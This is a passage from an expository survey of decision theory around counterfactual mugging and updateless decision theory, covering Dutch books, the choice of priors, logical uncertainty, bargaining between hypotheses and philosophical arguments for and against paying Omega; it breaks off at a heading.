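A puzzle by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh produces a similar conflict without copies or memory loss, so it is known as his "non-anthropic problem". (Anthropic reasoning means drawing inferences from the fact that you are one observer and not another.) Ten people who want to help the same charity go into separate rooms, and someone tosses a fair coin. One of them is randomly chosen to be a "decider" if it lands heads, and nine are if it lands tails. Each decider learns their own role and must say "yea" or "nay".

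If all the deciders say "yea", the charity gets $100 after heads and $1,000 after tails. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing. Beforehand, the group would plan to say "nay", which is worth $700, because saying "yea" is worth only 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550. But once you learn that you are a decider, your credence in tails rises to 0.9. If you assume that the other deciders will reason as you do, "yea" now seems to be worth

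0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910.

Your updated credence is correct, because nine in ten people who become deciders do so after tails. But if everyone acts on this calculation, the charity gets $150 less on average.

We can turn this into something close to counterfactual mugging by using ten copies of you who share a bank account. Nine become deciders after tails and one after heads. The deciders all reason alike, and if they accept an offer, the account loses $1 after tails and gains $5 after heads. By the prior, accepting is worth 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. After you update on being a decider, it seems to be worth

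0.1 × $5 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.40.

As the number of copies grows, with all but one becoming deciders after tails, a decider's credence in heads approaches zero. With a thousand copies, that credence is 0.1%, and accepting seems to be worth −$0.994. Counterfactual mugging is the limiting case, in which the person asked to pay is certain of tails. The prior value of accepting stays at $2.

An updateless agent accepts in every version. If you agree that the ten copies should accept, it may seem arbitrary to refuse when the credence in heads finally reaches zero. But there is another explanation of the mistake in the calculation that gives −$0.40. It counts the nine deciders once when it raises the credence in tails to 0.9, and again when it treats your answer as settling what all nine do. If you take responsibility for only a ninth of the loss, accepting is worth

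0.1 × $5 − 0.9 × ($1/9) = $0.40.

The offer is worth accepting with any finite number of copies when it is divided this way. In counterfactual mugging, however, Omega asks only one person for money after tails, so that person has nobody to share the loss with, and nobody makes a decision after heads. You can therefore accept Psy-Kosh's lesson and still refuse to pay Omega.

### Conitzer's Dutch book

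A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one at a time, even though together they guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015) explains in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that Rachael Briggs had proved CDT thirders and EDT halfers safe from Dutch books in ordinary Sleeping Beauty cases. Her proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer drops this assumption and finds a case where EDT agents lose money whether they are halfers or thirders.

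Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering any earlier awakening. One fair coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another that costs $24 and pays $33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

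| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +$22 | −$20 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −$24 | +$9 twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

The first bet is worth $1 on average, so CDT and EDT agents both accept it. Now suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. It could be Monday, with either grey or black to follow, or Tuesday, after a black room on Monday. Halfers and thirders should agree that these three possibilities are equally likely, so her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. A CDT agent refuses the second bet because it expects a payout of (2/3) × $33 = $22, which is less than the bet's price.

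An EDT agent reasons that white and black rooms are alike in every way that matters, so accepting now is evidence that she also accepts in a black room. If the second coin landed on "opposite", she expects to win $9 twice. Accepting is therefore worth

(2/3) × $18 − (1/3) × $24 = $4.

She accepts in both kinds of room, and is certain to lose $2 overall.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a possibility that Beauty has ruled out. If her rooms had been black and then grey, accepting in the black room would have lost her $24. Waking in a white room rules out that sequence, so she ignores the loss, but she still counts the gains from accepting in black rooms in the worlds that remain. An updateless EDT agent would consider all four sequences of rooms and refuse the second bet, because accepting it whenever it is available loses $3 on average.

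An EDT agent could avoid the trap by denying that her action in a white room is evidence of her action in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if you see Kim being kind to someone on her left, you should also expect her to be kind to people on her right. He also describes a version without amnesia, in which two psychologically identical Beauties share an account, one waking in white rooms and the other in black, and they lose money in the same way.

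### Why an EDT agent might accept the loss

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a LessWrong post from 2024, defends EDT agents who update on which observer they are. Its main example is a Dutch book against an EDT thirder in the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem. With convenient amounts, Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins $17 after heads and loses $14 after tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses $19 after heads and wins $6 after tails. The Sunday bet is worth $1.50. When she wakes, she thinks that tails has a probability of 2/3 and that she takes the bet on both days if it landed tails, so she values accepting at

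(1/3) × (−$19) + (2/3) × $12 = $1.67.

If she takes every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin landed.

The post's first reply is that Beauty can avoid this loss if she can commit herself on Sunday. She has nothing to update on yet, and can see that taking only the Sunday bet is better than taking them all. If she can't commit, she has to decide when she wakes, after she has already taken the Sunday bet. Refusing the later bets would leave her $17 ahead after heads but $14 behind after tails. She thinks tails is more likely, so she accepts them. The post compares this to the view that you should commit to paying Omega if you get the chance, but should refuse to pay if you are "born into" the problem after the coin has landed.

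This reply explains why Beauty's choice on waking makes sense to her, but she still expects to lose money even if she knows on Sunday that she will take the later bets. If she takes the Sunday bet too, she is certain to lose $2. If she declines it, she does worse on average, losing $19 after heads and winning $12 after tails, for an average loss of $3.50. An updateless agent would take only the Sunday bet, without needing to commit to refusing the later ones.

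Beauty could also avoid this Dutch book by becoming a halfer. The post's objection is that your beliefs about the world shouldn't depend on your decision theory. If they did, someone unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT would have to adjust their credence in heads to match how convinced they were by each. Their credence might also have to depend on how much they cared about other people in their position, since the argument for not updating relies on their caring about them equally. Conitzer's example also shows that an EDT agent can be Dutch-booked even as a halfer.

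A commenter raised a different worry, that it would be odd if updating were correct but hardly any agents did it. The commenter reasoned that an agent that expects its future selves to update in ways it dislikes has reason to make them updateless, so most agents may eventually descend from ones that did this. The post's author replied that those agents would refuse to update because their predecessors had bound them, but that he had no such predecessor and saw no reason to act as if he did.

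## Which beliefs the updateless agent should start from

UDT recommends paying Omega only if the agent's prior gives heads a high enough probability (above 1/101 in the standard case). CDT and EDT use only the agent's current credences, so applying them doesn't require specifying what the agent should have believed earlier.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, discusses where the two 0.5s in the usual calculation come from. You never had a credence of 0.5 in heads, so you have to construct a prior to apply UDT, and there is more than one way to do it.

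### Three candidates for the prior

Cohesive decision theory scores strategies by the agent's "initial credences", and Meacham considers three readings of that term. The first is the earliest credences the agent ever had, but he thinks it seems arbitrary to use those instead of, say, the agent's last ones. He prefers the second, "ur-priors", which are the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think ur-priors are the same for everyone, while subjective Bayesians think they can differ. The third, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

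Whether the agent pays Omega can depend on which of these candidates it starts from. Suppose an agent comes into existence an hour after the toss, already certain that the coin landed tails. If it starts from its first credences, the policy of paying is worth −$100, so it refuses. If it starts from its ur-prior, which leaves out everything it knows about the result and gives heads a probability of 0.5, it pays. Under the third candidate, the answer depends on whether the agent's "situation" includes its inborn knowledge of the coin.

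You might also be unsure what your initial credences were. For this case, Meacham suggests averaging over the possibilities, weighted by how likely you now think each one is. Suppose your credence is α that you began with 0.5 in heads, and 1 − α that you began certain of tails. Paying is then worth

4,950α − 100(1 − α) = 5,050α − 100,

so you should pay if α is above about 2%. An agent that follows this rule updates on evidence about its own past beliefs, but not on the coin.

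The prior can leave open whether the coin is fair. Suppose you have watched the coin land heads in about half of 1,000 earlier tosses. You can choose a policy for what to do if Omega asks you to pay after you have seen that record. If Omega predicts what you would do if you had those memories, this policy matters only in worlds that contain the record, and in those worlds a reasonable prior makes heads and tails about equally likely on the next toss.

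### A predictor who rewards refusal

One of the earliest objections to paying, in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, introduces a second predictor, Nomega. Nomega is as honest and accurate as Omega but never asks you for anything. It predicts whether you would pay Omega after tails and gives you $10,000 if you would refuse.

Let p be the prior probability that you meet Nomega, and 1 − p the probability that you meet Omega. Then

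EU(pay) = 4,950(1 − p)

EU(refuse) = 10,000p.

Paying is better only if p is below about 0.331. Omega has to be slightly more than twice as likely as Nomega, because Nomega always rewards refusers, while Omega rewards payers only after heads. A commenter who did this calculation with smaller stakes concluded that the usual explanations of why UDT pays are incomplete.

A UDT agent can't reply that Nomega no longer matters now that it has met Omega, because that would be updating on the meeting. If it could do that, it could also update on having seen tails, and then it would refuse to pay. A CDT or EDT agent could give this reply, but it would refuse to pay anyway. Another commenter put this as a dilemma. A prior from before you met Omega still includes Nomega, while one from afterwards should also include the fact that the coin landed tails.

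People who say that UDT pays are choosing a prior that includes Omega's visit but not the result of the toss. Abram Demski pointed out in 2024 that in the usual description of the problem the coin has already landed tails, and people then construct a 50–50 prior before applying UDT. He thinks this step deserves study in its own right.

A UDT agent can consistently say that Nomega was always much less likely than Omega. It can also appeal to symmetry. Metanomega, another predictor from the same discussion, gives $10,000 to people who would pay Omega. If the prior probabilities of Omega, Nomega and Metanomega are o, n and m, paying is better when

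4,950o > 10,000(n − m).

If Nomega and Metanomega are equally likely, their effects cancel out and the agent pays, however unlikely Omega is. But if the prior probabilities are one in a billion for Omega, two in a billion for Nomega and one in a billion for Metanomega, then n − m is one in a billion, the same as Omega's probability, and the agent refuses. A UDT agent's answer can therefore depend on the relative probabilities of beings it has never met and considers almost impossible.

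### When the coin is a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks you for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid had it been even.

A coin that landed tails could have landed heads without contradiction, but the definition of pi settles every digit, so the branch with the prize is logically impossible. Still, before you work out the digit, you have no reason to think it more likely to be even than odd. If your prior gives each a probability of 0.5, the policy of paying is again worth $4,950.

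Omega's prediction is harder to define. Suppose the game uses the next digit, which is 5, so Omega has to work out whether you would have paid if the digit had been even. If Omega simply ran your mind, and you calculated the digit before answering, you would find that it was odd. You could then plan to pay if the digit was odd and refuse if it was even. This plan would win the prize without ever costing you $100, because Omega never asks for money when the digit is odd. Nesov's Omega prevents this by changing your program so that the calculation returns "even", then seeing what the rest of the program does.

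One commenter asked what would happen if Omega used the parity of 0 instead of the parity of a digit of pi. To find out what you would do if 0 were odd, Omega would have to change much more of your thinking, and the result would depend on which parts it changed, so the commenter concluded that there is no objective answer. But there is an objective answer if Omega only predicts what you would do after being *told* that the digit was even, because it can run your unmodified program with that message.

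### How much mathematics the prior should ignore

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as Cousin_it, gives an argument for paying even when you know the digit. In his example, an AI has to write a second program that will play the game with a digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit but the program can, and the AI will receive any winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay when Omega asks, which is equivalent to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 will accept, so it will write a program that still pays after calculating that the digit is even.

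To that program, paying may look like giving away $100 because 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev found this conclusion startling but thought it followed if the AI could bet on digits of pi and wanted its successor to act as it would have planned. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes the same tension by contrasting a "stupid" agent, which can't calculate the digit and should pay, with a "smart" one that can.

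The argument doesn't apply to every mathematical fact. If Omega had used 2 + 2 in place of a digit of pi, the AI would have known the answer when it wrote the program and had no reason to make the program pay. The prior therefore has to leave out some mathematics but not all of it. An agent that ignored all arithmetic could not work out that $4,950 is more than nothing. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski says the agent should ignore enough to give Omega the money, but not so much that it fails to understand the problem and acts at random.

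Some natural priors already contain too much information. A common way to construct a prior is to give more weight to hypotheses that a short computer program can generate. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that a short program can produce all the digits of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer one. Such a prior therefore already assigns high probability to the true digit, so it gives the agent almost no reason to pay.

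### Paying every week

Demski extended the game in 2024 to show how UDT can conflict with learning. In this version, Omega returns every week forever and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 in each week for which it predicted you would pay.

UDT recommends paying every time, because each week's payment has the same expected value under the prior, $4,950, and the agent never changes the prior. After ten years, the agent will have given Omega about $52,000. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent will keep paying for the sake of a case that could never have occurred.

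Several readers were happy to keep paying forever. One pointed out that the repeated game is much like a single game in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, so anyone who accepts UDT's reasoning in the original problem should accept it here. Demski agreed that the example would mainly persuade people who already shared his intuition, and he came to prefer a different example.

Suppose a UDT agent's prior gives a probability of 0.5 to living on Earth, where it will meet Omega, and 0.5 to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act on Earth as CDT or EDT recommends. If the reward is $10,000, a policy of paying Omega is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. The agent therefore refuses, even though it can see that it is on Earth.

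The lizards play the same role as Nomega, but Demski uses them to make a point about learning. An agent that knows little about the world needs a broad prior, one that gives weight to many hypotheses, so that it can learn from evidence which is true. Such a prior is likely to include strange worlds like the lizards'. A CDT or EDT agent can ignore Lizard World once it sees that it is on Earth, but a UDT agent may keep acting for the lizards' benefit for the rest of its life.

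Other theories also have trouble with strange hypotheses. A CDT agent might think that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and it may see nothing in life that rules this out. Another objection is that the prior may contain as many worlds that punish a given policy as reward it, so their effects would cancel out. Demski accepted that he had overstated how often the lizards would determine the agent's actions, but he doubted that everything would cancel out.

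### Revising the prior

LessWrong's page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) describes a family of proposals that let an agent change some of its probabilities without updating on all its evidence. The idea comes from *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, who consider agents that have failed to think of a relevant possibility. A "closed-minded" agent keeps its old policy when it later thinks of that possibility. An "open-minded" agent works out what prior it should have started with had it known of the possibility, then follows the best policy by that prior among those consistent with what it has already done.

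This differs from updating. An open-minded agent that already knew the coin could land either way doesn't become aware of a new possibility when it sees tails, so it still pays Omega. If it had never heard of such a game, Omega's explanation would make it aware of both heads and tails, and it would ask what prior it should have given them. It could settle on 0.5 for each, even though it never actually held that prior. If it later thought of Nomega, it would revise its prior again, and it would stop paying if it decided that Nomega's probability should have been above 0.331.

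The main drawback is that others can exploit an open-minded agent. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken between Alice and a perfect predictor who moves first. Alice gets 0 if she drives straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor drives straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will drive straight whatever it does, while a crazy predictor always drives straight.

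At first, Alice thinks all predictors are normal, so she plans never to swerve. If one drives at her anyway, she realises that crazy predictors may exist. Let c be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given them. Driving on is worth −10c and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves if c is above 0.1. For example, if she gives normal and crazy predictors equal probability, driving on is worth −5, so she swerves.

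A normal predictor can exploit this by driving at Alice, so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have made the predictor swerve and got 0. Macé and colleagues also describe an agent that revises its policy only when nobody could exploit the change. In this game, that agent never swerves, even when its revised prior makes a crash likely enough that swerving would be better. Macé and colleagues prefer the first version, which follows the best policy by its revised prior even though this leaves it open to some exploitation.

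Demski defends open-mindedness on the grounds that we don't know exactly which prior we endorse. Suppose you want to build a superintelligent UDT agent that uses your prior, and you have narrowed that prior down to two candidates. You can't tell which is right, but the agent will be able to. If acting on a fixed mixture of the two could lead to disaster, you would want the agent to find out which is right and use it. Demski argues that we are in the same position, so we should also be willing to revise our priors as we learn which ones we endorse.

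Demski also considers a rule that would make the agent learn eventually. The agent uses UDT but updates its prior on each observation after a delay, so that every observation is eventually included. It would pay Omega at first and later stop. He doesn't insist on this rule, and it has an obvious drawback, since an agent that knows it will stop paying has a reason to modify itself before the toss so that it keeps paying.

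One critic thought any such compromise would face the same difficulty, because someone might punish an agent even for learning which beliefs it endorses. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen. When he wrote his defence, he knew of no proof that a UDT agent would choose to remain one if it could modify itself. In 2025, he and two colleagues sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT, but such results depend on assumptions about the agent and its environment.

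### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives a more precise way to limit the influence of worlds the agent has ruled out. His main example is an AI whose makers value either rainbows or puppies, with equal prior probability. The AI will soon be able to find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

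The makers might care only about the universe they actually live in, or they might also care about what the AI would have done if they had valued the other thing. The table gives the expected value of each policy in both cases.

| Policy | Makers care about one universe | Makers care about both universes |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what the makers value | 95 | 95 |
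| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, a UDT agent learns what its makers value and acts on it. In the second, it always makes rainbows because they are worth slightly more, even if it discovers that its makers wanted puppies.

Geometric UDT treats the choice of policy as a negotiation between the hypotheses. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback, which is called the Nash bargaining solution. In the second case above, the AI's fallback is to make what its makers value. Any change that helped one hypothesis would hurt the other, so the AI keeps to the fallback.

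One commenter objected that if the makers really care equally about both universes, always making rainbows is correct. Demski replied that his proposal suits people who are unsure of their true values and want to avoid a policy that could ignore them completely.

In counterfactual mugging, whether the agent pays depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under heads but loses $100 under tails. Because paying doesn't benefit both hypotheses, the agent falls back on refusing. If a single hypothesis includes both results, the agent maximises expected value and pays.

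In 2024, Demski sketched a different bargain, in which the agent pays some of the time. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega visits it five times because of the same coin toss. If the version of the agent that sees heads and the version that sees tails can't agree, each gets nothing. The agent maximises the product of its final balance after heads and its final balance after tails.

| Times you pay | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Product |
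|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas ordinary UDT pays all five times. The agent would never pay if its fallback were to keep its $500.

Geometric UDT also has trouble when two hypotheses are exact opposites, so that any policy that gains under one loses under the other. The product of the gains then can't rise above zero, even if some policy would gain under every other hypothesis. A very broad prior might contain an opposite for every hypothesis. Demski suggests that the agent might then have to choose a policy that gains under only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses.

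### Learning against commitment

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto argues that no general rule can give an agent all the benefits of both learning and commitment. An agent whose future acts depend on what it learns can respond better to its circumstances, but other agents may be able to exploit that dependence. It can prevent them from exploiting its response to a piece of information by committing to ignore that information, but it may then be stuck with a policy based on poor beliefs.

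A game of Chicken illustrates the danger. Suppose both drivers follow UDT, and each starts with a credence of only 5% that the other will drive on regardless. With Alice's payoffs, both would commit to driving straight on and crash. CDT or EDT agents would swerve on seeing that the other had committed, which avoids a crash but lets an aggressive opponent win every time.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. It can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. For example, if someone offers the agent a prize for naming a digit of pi, it can calculate the digit, collect the prize, and still pay Omega if Omega asks for money because of the same digit.

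Soto agreed that the agent can learn the digit, but replied that it still has to rely on its prior to decide when its acts should depend on what it learns. Updateless agents with different priors may therefore make incompatible commitments, as the two drivers do. He saw no convincing reason to expect even very intelligent agents to start from priors that would avoid this.

One commenter proposed updating on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss, but refuse if it had calculated the digit of pi for itself. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and the commenter was willing to give up the expected gains from games with mathematical coins. Soto doubted that a sharp line separates calculation from observation, and pointed out that other agents might still gain by committing themselves before they had done the relevant calculations.

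## Arguments for and against paying

Supporters of paying usually argue that you should act as if you had committed yourself to paying before the toss, because you would have done so if you had known about the game and been able to commit. Opponents accept that you would have, but reply that you made no commitment, so you are free to keep the $100.

### What to do if you couldn't commit

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend a reply of this kind using a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within minutes. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 a unit of utility to her, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden and she will lose 10 units.

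Suppose Eve can't bind herself, and is sure that what she does with one piece won't influence what she does with the others. If she takes only finitely many of the others, taking this one gets her more apple without getting her expelled. If she takes infinitely many, God will expel her anyway, so she may as well have the extra apple. She therefore takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after ten pieces, she would have had about 0.999.

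Arntzenius and colleagues accept that each of Eve's choices is rational. To make this more palatable, they imagine that she has infinitely many advisers, each alone in a cubicle and responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others recommend, so he serves Eve best by recommending that she take piece 37, and the same reasoning applies to every other adviser. They conclude that rational people in such situations are punished "for their inability to self bind". They also reject norms of rationality that apply only to a whole series of choices, because people face their choices one at a time and such a norm could not motivate anyone at the moment of choosing.

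A CDT or EDT agent can say the same about Omega. It would have committed to paying if it could, but it couldn't, and refusing is the best act available now. The $4,950 it missed shows that the ability to commit is valuable, which nobody disputes.

Even if you had bound yourself to pay, that might not make paying a rational decision. Schwarz writes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that people who bind themselves turn their future selves into automatons that carry out a plan without deciding anything. He has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself. Such an agent might therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem, though he thinks no agent could rationally decide to.

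Meacham rejects the principle behind the defence of Eve, which he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He compares the principle to a defence of CDT in Death in Damascus. In this case, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting for him there. The more confident the man becomes that he will go to one city, the more strongly CDT favours the other. Some defenders of CDT point out that this instability goes away if the man can choose by a coin toss whose outcome Death can't foresee, which would give him a 50% chance of surviving.

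Meacham replies that a man with such a coin faces a different problem. Omniscience would help him too, but nobody thinks we can ignore a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. Similarly, saying that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself only describes a situation she isn't in. Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that a loss doesn't count against a theory if no theory could have avoided it without binding. But this doesn't excuse the losses of CDT and EDT, because Eve can stop after finitely many pieces without binding herself if she follows his cohesive decision theory.

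This argument is more convincing in Eve's case than in Omega's. Eve ends up with −9 when she could have had nearly 1, and nobody thinks that is a good result. In Omega's case, someone who refuses to pay after tails ends up $100 richer than someone who pays. If the Binding Principle is rejected, defenders of CDT and EDT can't use it to excuse a bad result, but they don't agree that refusing to pay Omega is a bad result.

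### Theories that don't recommend themselves

Before the toss, neither CDT nor EDT is self-recommending, because each ranks a committed payer above its own followers. Meacham regards this kind of failure as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for another rule. He also finds it in other problems. CDT ranks someone who takes only the first 100 pieces of apple above Eve, who follows CDT, and EDT ranks someone who always takes just one transparent box above its own followers, who take both.

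However, whether a theory recommends itself depends on when you ask. After the coin lands tails, an agent that follows CDT ranks refusing highest and refuses. The earlier ranking counts against CDT only if there is a reason to give your earlier point of view authority over your present one, and DiGiovanni doubts that there is. He appeals to Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, according to which you at different times are no more a single decision-maker than you and other people are. If that is right, you have no general duty to carry out what an earlier self would have planned.

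People often raise a similar complaint with Meacham, asking why it is reasonable to follow your initial credences instead of your current ones. He thinks the complaint is hard to state without assuming the answer. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by your current credences, the complaint presupposes that standard decision theory is right. If it means doing what cohesive decision theory prescribes, someone who follows that theory is already reasonable. And if the question is why we should believe the theory at all, he answers that we should to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice.

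This means the argument again depends on intuitions about cases, and people's intuitions about Omega differ. Meacham also admits that some of cohesive decision theory's recommendations are strange. He describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. The strategy of going and not drinking scores highest, so the theory recommends going, even though she expects to drink.

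*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from 2026, proposes following UDT's recommendations as a way to cooperate with your past self, and no longer treating them as decision theory. This makes paying seem less absurd, since people often keep promises even when doing so leaves them worse off. In Nesov's version, though, your past self had never heard of Omega and had no plan for you to honour, so you would be cooperating with a wish you only imagine your past self having.

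### Who ends up richer

Yudkowsky and Soares think the main reason to accept a decision theory is its success at getting utility. Payers get $4,950 more than refusers on average across both results of the toss, so paying is much better by this measure.

But when Omega asks you for money, you know that your coin landed tails, and among people who see tails, those who refuse do better. Supporters of paying can't settle the matter by citing the average over everyone, because that assumes the heads branch should still count, which is what the two sides disagree about. Critics who cite only the people who saw tails assume that it shouldn't.

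One LessWrong commenter tried to avoid relying on averages by letting both players bet on the coin before the toss. If the refuser bets X dollars on heads at even odds, the payer can bet 5,050 − X dollars on tails, or X − 5,050 dollars on heads if X is more than 5,050.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuser's total | X | −X |
| Payer's total | 10,000 − (5,050 − X) = 4,950 + X | −100 + (5,050 − X) = 4,950 − X |
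| Payer's lead | $4,950 | $4,950 |

If the refuser doesn't bet, for example, the payer bets $5,050 on tails and gains $4,950 whichever way the coin lands. An even bet adds as much to one result as it takes from the other, so the refuser's totals for heads and tails always add up to $0 and the payer's always add up to $9,900. The refuser therefore can't finish ahead of the payer on both heads and tails.

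The obvious objection to the betting argument is that no such bet was available. You first hear of the game after the toss, and if you had known about it earlier, you could simply have committed to paying. The bets also don't change what happens once the coin has landed. Someone who bet $5,050 on tails and then sees tails would still be $100 richer if they refused to pay. The argument does answer the objection that $4,950 is only an average and may not appeal to someone who dislikes risk, since a payer with access to bets can turn it into a certain gain. Like the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, though, it changes the problem to make payers richer on either result.

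Schwarz questions whether we can say in general which dispositions make people richer. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has worked out what you would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if you would take two boxes there, and nothing if you would take one. You may now take the opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. Everyone should take both, but people who would take two boxes in the original problem get $1,001,000, while those who would take one get $1,000. Schwarz thinks this case is no more far-fetched or unfair than the original.

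A commenter replied that everyday life contains many situations like Newcomb's problem but hardly any like Newcomb's Revenge, because people judge one another's character when deciding whom to trust. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so many of these situations stop resembling Newcomb's problem once we count everything people value. The dispute about Omega also depends on how likely each situation is. Refusing to pay is more profitable if you are likely enough to meet Nomega, the predictor who rewards refusers.

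### Whether the theories answer different questions

Perhaps both sides are right. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which says what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. In chess, the goal is checkmate, but you will play better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing your queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill treats CDT and EDT as criteria that judge acts directly. He says supporters of FDT mostly ask which procedure would serve an agent best over its lifetime, then judge acts by whether they conform to it.

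He doesn't think FDT is clearly the best procedure even by that standard. The best procedure depends on the world, and in a world where people burn FDT's followers at the stake, any other theory would be better. A human brain also couldn't do the calculations that any of these theories requires at every moment, so the best procedure for a person is probably a collection of rough rules.

MacAskill instead proposes applying CDT to everything we might want to evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. Under this "global" CDT, defecting can be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though you should be the sort of person who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what you are like. Similarly, it can be true that you should have been the sort of person who pays Omega and that you should now refuse. But being that sort of person is right only while it can still influence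 what Omega does. After tails, if Omega will never return, you should refuse and be disposed to refuse from now on.

Demski rejects this reconciliation because he thinks it leaves out part of what a decision problem is. CDT and EDT need only your current credences, your utilities and the acts available to you, which together make up what Demski calls a decision point. In his view, a full decision problem must also specify how an agent reaches that point. He calls this the problem's "construction" in a comment on MacAskill's critique. Formally, a construction takes a decision procedure, runs it wherever the story requires, and returns an outcome, which may depend partly on chance. Wei Dai's short program for counterfactual mugging works similarly. You can substitute any procedure for S, and those that pay do better on average.

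Demski argues that we need constructions to tell whether a case is a fair test of a theory. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, followers of CDT would all smoke, so the statistics in the story would be false of them. The agent's beliefs are consistent at the decision point, so the error appears only when you try to put CDT agents into the problem and find that they would have been given the wrong probabilities. Demski calls a problem "calibrated" for a procedure when the agent's probabilities match what the construction produces.

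How strict this requirement should be affects what Omega may do. A looser version lets Omega consider how you would respond to seeing tails when the coin has landed heads. By this standard, the game is a fair test, and paying gives the best average result. A stricter version requires every agent whose choice the problem depends on to have accurate beliefs about its own situation, including an agent that Omega only imagines. That agent would have to suspect that it might be imaginary, which can give CDT and EDT agents a reason to pay too. Demski prefers the looser version because it seems to cover more problems, but he accepts that the two may be equally general.

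A defender of CDT can accept all this and still say, as MacAskill did, that averaging over a construction evaluates procedures. The disagreement is then about what decision theory is for. Schwarz prefers to test theories on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test than selfish FDT agents. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

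Demski answers that an agent is a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, so good advice should not set some of them against others. If you refuse after tails, you save $100 but cost the person you would have been after heads $10,000. But he acknowledges that this is a conflict only if the two share a purpose. Someone who wants money in the actual world, whichever world that turns out to be, can consistently refuse.

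MacAskill also objects to judging acts by the prior. Suppose you expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones but find, after trying both, that you prefer hummus. Your prior seems to recommend avocado. Demski replies that a policy can depend on what you have learned, and that by the prior, the best policy is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. The objection therefore fails, because your lunch doesn't depend on what you would have chosen if you had preferred avocado.

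### Bomb

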